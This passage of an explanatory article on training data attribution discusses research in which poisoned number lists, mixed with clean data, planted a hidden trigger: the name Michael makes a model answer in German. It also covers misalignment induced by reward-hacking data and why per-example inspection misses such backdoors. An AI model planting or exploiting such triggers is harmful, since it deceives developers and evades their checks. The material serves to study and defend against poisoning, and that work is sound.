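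The extra training steps that come with more data do not explain the German results. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture used produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent. In the reward-hacking experiment, every run had the same number of steps.

The clean data had to provide a contrast. When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. The German answers also disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions. This requirement was looser in the reward-hacking experiment. With clean data from Alpaca, the public instruction set, 9.7 per cent of answers were still misaligned, while with maths word problems the figure was 6.0 per cent, no higher than with the poison alone.

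The German result is the most convincing, because the trait is easy to recognise and the rate for other names stayed at zero. The persona figures are probably too high, because a person who checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century found a coherent persona in only 55.5 per cent of them. The misalignment rates are slightly inflated because they come from the worst of five checkpoints. By this measure, students trained only on clean data reached 5.4 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the original model.

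It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers used two small language models, built the data themselves and mostly chose artificial triggers. Gemma-3-4b learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. Risky financial advice also made student models misaligned without clean data, which mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. The effect also occurred in a small digit classifier, which learned a similar backdoor in which a white patch makes it read other digits as 7. Adding clean images of the poisoned digits raised the rate of these errors from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

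### Which feature gets the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two features: $u$, which represents the task of continuing a list, and $v$, which represents the trigger, the name Michael. The regression predicts how strongly a response should show the German trait as $w_{\text{task}}u + w_{\text{trig}}v$.

Suppose first that each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Every poisoned example contains both features and has a target of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. If training finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, both weights are 0.5. An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model predicts 0.5. Now add clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger and have a target of 0. The only perfect fit is then a weight of 0 for the task and 1 for the trigger,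 so the prediction for Michael's question doubles to 1.

A training step on a clean example doesn't change the trigger weight, because the example doesn't contain the trigger. The step lowers the task weight, which opens prediction gaps on the poisoned examples, and the next steps on those examples raise the trigger weight.

If the two features were equal in size, training on poison alone should produce half the full effect, but the real students answered Michael in German 0 per cent of the time. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task feature is much larger than the trigger, since the trigger is only a name. A large feature needs only a small weight, so a preference for small weights makes the prediction depend mostly on that feature. If the task feature has a size of 5 and the trigger a size of 1, the best weights for poison alone are 5/26 and 1/26. The trigger then contributes only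 0.04 to the prediction, and adding clean data can raise this to 1.

Their full model is a ridge regression, which balances the fit against a penalty on the weights. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be what the two features contribute to the prediction on a poisoned example. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

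The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalties on the two contributions, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task feature is larger. The number $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of prompt without the trigger. Clean examples thus work exactly like a heavier penalty on crediting the task. The share of the trait that the model credits to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

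With the illustrative constants in the paper, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and closely matched clean data ($q = 1$), the formula gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Trigger's share, $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

These values rise and fall much as the rate of German answers does, though they are not themselves rates. The formula also predicts that a training set of fixed size has the strongest effect at some intermediate share of poisoned lists. With 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when all or none were poisoned and reached 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were. A second set of runs gave only 36.7 per cent at the same share, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

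Activations in two students also fit the explanation. In a student trained on poison alone, activations shifted slightly towards German for every name, as expected if the model links German to the task. In a student trained on a mixture, the shift for Michael was six times as large, and the shift for other names was almost perpendicular to the German direction. However, the regression cannot explain why Gemma eventually learned from poison alone, or why students trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam never answered in German.

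### When no single example matters

In the opposite case, redundancy, many examples teach the same thing and the model needs only some of them. The best evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting image. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) asked how much each generated picture would have changed if any one training image had been missing. They call the largest such change the counterfactual radius.

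Training a new model without each image would have taken far too much computing, so the researchers trained several models on overlapping parts of the dataset and averaged their predictions. To omit an image, they dropped every model trained on it. They arranged the overlaps so that each of the other images was still in the training data of at least one remaining model. They then generated the picture again from the same noise.

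Across 24 such ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the counterfactual radius shrank as the training set grew. It also shrank when the researchers omitted all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. In one case, the training image closest to a generated landscape was a painting by Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's work from the 50,000 training images, the generated landscape hardly changed, so crediting Jones based on a search for similar images would have been a mistake.

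Each image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain the trend without any redundancy. To control for this, Dai and Gifford divided sets of digit images into 96 groups and omitted one group at a time, so they always removed the same proportion. The radius still shrank as the sets grew. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, most with one image missing, and found the same decline between sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. This second check rules out the ensembles as the cause, but only for very small datasets.

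Dai and Gifford propose redundancy as the explanation but did not measure it directly. They expect other kinds of model to behave similarly because the redundancy is in the data, but they tested only image generators. Large models can occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, so some outputs can still be traced to a single image. Their results also leave open whether one can trace a picture to a larger group of images.

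A random 5 per cent of Paulo and colleagues' dataset of bad career advice caused about as much misalignment in language models as the whole dataset, which is consistent with redundancy among the examples.

### What goes wrong when scores add up

Additive scores are popular because they are convenient. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that one can score each example once and then find the most influential group of any size by taking the highest-scoring examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining itself. Influence functions treat the outcome as a linear function of small changes in the examples' weights in the loss, which leaves out interactions between examples.

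When examples are redundant, adding up their individual effects can underestimate or overestimate their combined effect. Suppose that the 41 refusals of legal questions together raise the assistant's refusal rate from 10 to 70 per cent, and that removing any one of them lowers it by 0.2 points. The 41 removal effects add up to about 8 points, but removing all 41 refusals would lower the rate by 60. If the developer instead trained on each refusal alone, and the rate rose by 80 points each time, the effects would add up to 3,280 points.

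Heo and colleagues add a correction for pairs of examples. If $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i)$ is proportional to the estimated change in the weights from removing example $i$, and $u_S$ is the sum over a group $S$ in a dataset of $N$ examples, the estimated effect on a target $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

where $H_f$ is the curvature of the target. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second compares every pair of examples in the group and is large when they push the target in similar directions. In tests on six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected scores matched retraining better than the sums did. When the researchers used them to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, they beat the other methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing by ordinary influence scores did worse than choosing at random, partly because the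 top examples tend to resemble one another.

This correction would not detect homeopathic learning in the two-feature regression. The prediction for Michael's question is the trigger weight, so the target has no curvature and the second term is zero. The interaction arises earlier, when the clean examples change what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Gradient similarity also fails here, giving every clean example a score of zero, because a clean example's gradient involves only the task weight and the question's gradient involves only the trigger weight.

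Inspecting examples one at a time has the same weakness. None of Michael's number lists looks suspicious on its own, and removing one of the 5,000 would almost certainly make no difference. Even a developer who fine-tuned a model on the whole poisoned set would not find the backdoor, because it appears only after the set is mixed with other data. It is safer to fine-tune on the mixture the developer intends to use and to include prompts with each source's distinctive features when testing the resulting model.

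Ordinary data could contain such features by accident. Perhaps one contractor wrote all 41 legal refusals and began every prompt with "Hello there", while other contractors wrote helpful answers to legal questions that lacked the greeting. The assistant might then learn to refuse people who say "Hello there". Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

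### Other ways to define an example's effect

The counterfactual effect used so far is a leave-one-out effect. Measuring it takes one extra training run per example and seed, and it describes the example's effect only when all the others are present. A leave-group-out effect compares the full dataset with the dataset minus a chosen group. Measuring it takes only one extra run per group, but someone has to choose the groups, and 10,000 examples already form about 50 million pairs.

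Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, borrow a third definition from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. If $V(S)$ is the result of training on a subset $S$ of the $n$ examples, the value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

An example's Data Shapley value is the average improvement in performance from adding it when all the examples arrive in random order. Up to a constant factor, this is the only definition that meets three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two interchangeable examples get equal values, and an example's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each.

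We can compare the definitions using just two groups of data, A and B. In the first column below, A is the 5,000 poisoned lists and B is the 100,000 clean ones. The second column is an invented case in which either group alone would have the full effect.

| German answers to Michael (%) | Both groups needed | Either group enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 72 |
| B alone | 0 | 72 |
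| Both | 72 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each group | 72 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each group | 36 | 36 |

The leave-one-out effects add up to 144 in one case and 0 in the other, while the Shapley values always add up to the true total of 72. But the Shapley values are the same in both columns, so the developer can't use them to tell whether removing one group would help. They also attribute half of the backdoor to the clean lists. If the 41 legal refusals were interchangeable and solely responsible for the 60-point rise, the landlord pair's Shapley value would be about 1.5 points, even though removing it changes almost nothing. Dividing credit this way would be a reasonable basis for paying contributors, which was one of Ghorbani and Zou's aims, but it predicts the effect of deletion poorly.

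Calculating exact Shapley values requires a training run for every subset of the data, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ examples. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by adding examples one at a time in random order, retraining after each addition, and stopping when further examples barely change the model's performance. Without early stopping, a single ordering of 10,000 pairs would take 10,000 runs, and the estimate needs many orderings. In their experiments on small models, they found mislabelled data faster with Shapley values than with leave-one-out scores.

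One can also retrain on a sample of subsets and fit a function that predicts the result for all the others. The simplest such function, a linear datamodel, gives each group of data a fixed contribution. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use a sum of products instead:

$$\hat v = \sum_{k=1}^{R} g_{k1}(z_1)\; g_{k2}(z_2) \cdots g_{kd}(z_d)$$

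Here $d$ is the number of groups, and $z_j$ is 1 if training includes group $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each factor $g_{kj}$ has one fitted value for each case, so the function needs $2dR$ parameters instead of a separate value for each of the $2^d$ subsets. A single product can represent a result that requires every group, $z_1 z_2 \cdots z_d$. Two terms can represent a result for which any one group is enough, $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_d)$. One can also calculate Shapley values from the fitted function without further retraining.

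On a reasoning task with 24 groups, which the researchers designed to have strong interactions, a related version had 89 per cent less prediction error than the linear model. It required training about 1,000 small transformers from scratch, each on a different one of the 16.8 million possible subsets. In a more ordinary test of fine-tuning on factual associations, allowing interactions raised the share of variation explained only from 0.579 to 0.668, so the linear model already captured most of what either model could predict. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for much ordinary data, but a developer cannot know this for a particular dataset without retraining on combinations of its parts. Heidari and colleagues' approach makes that feasible for a few dozen groups, but not for 10,000 separate pairs.
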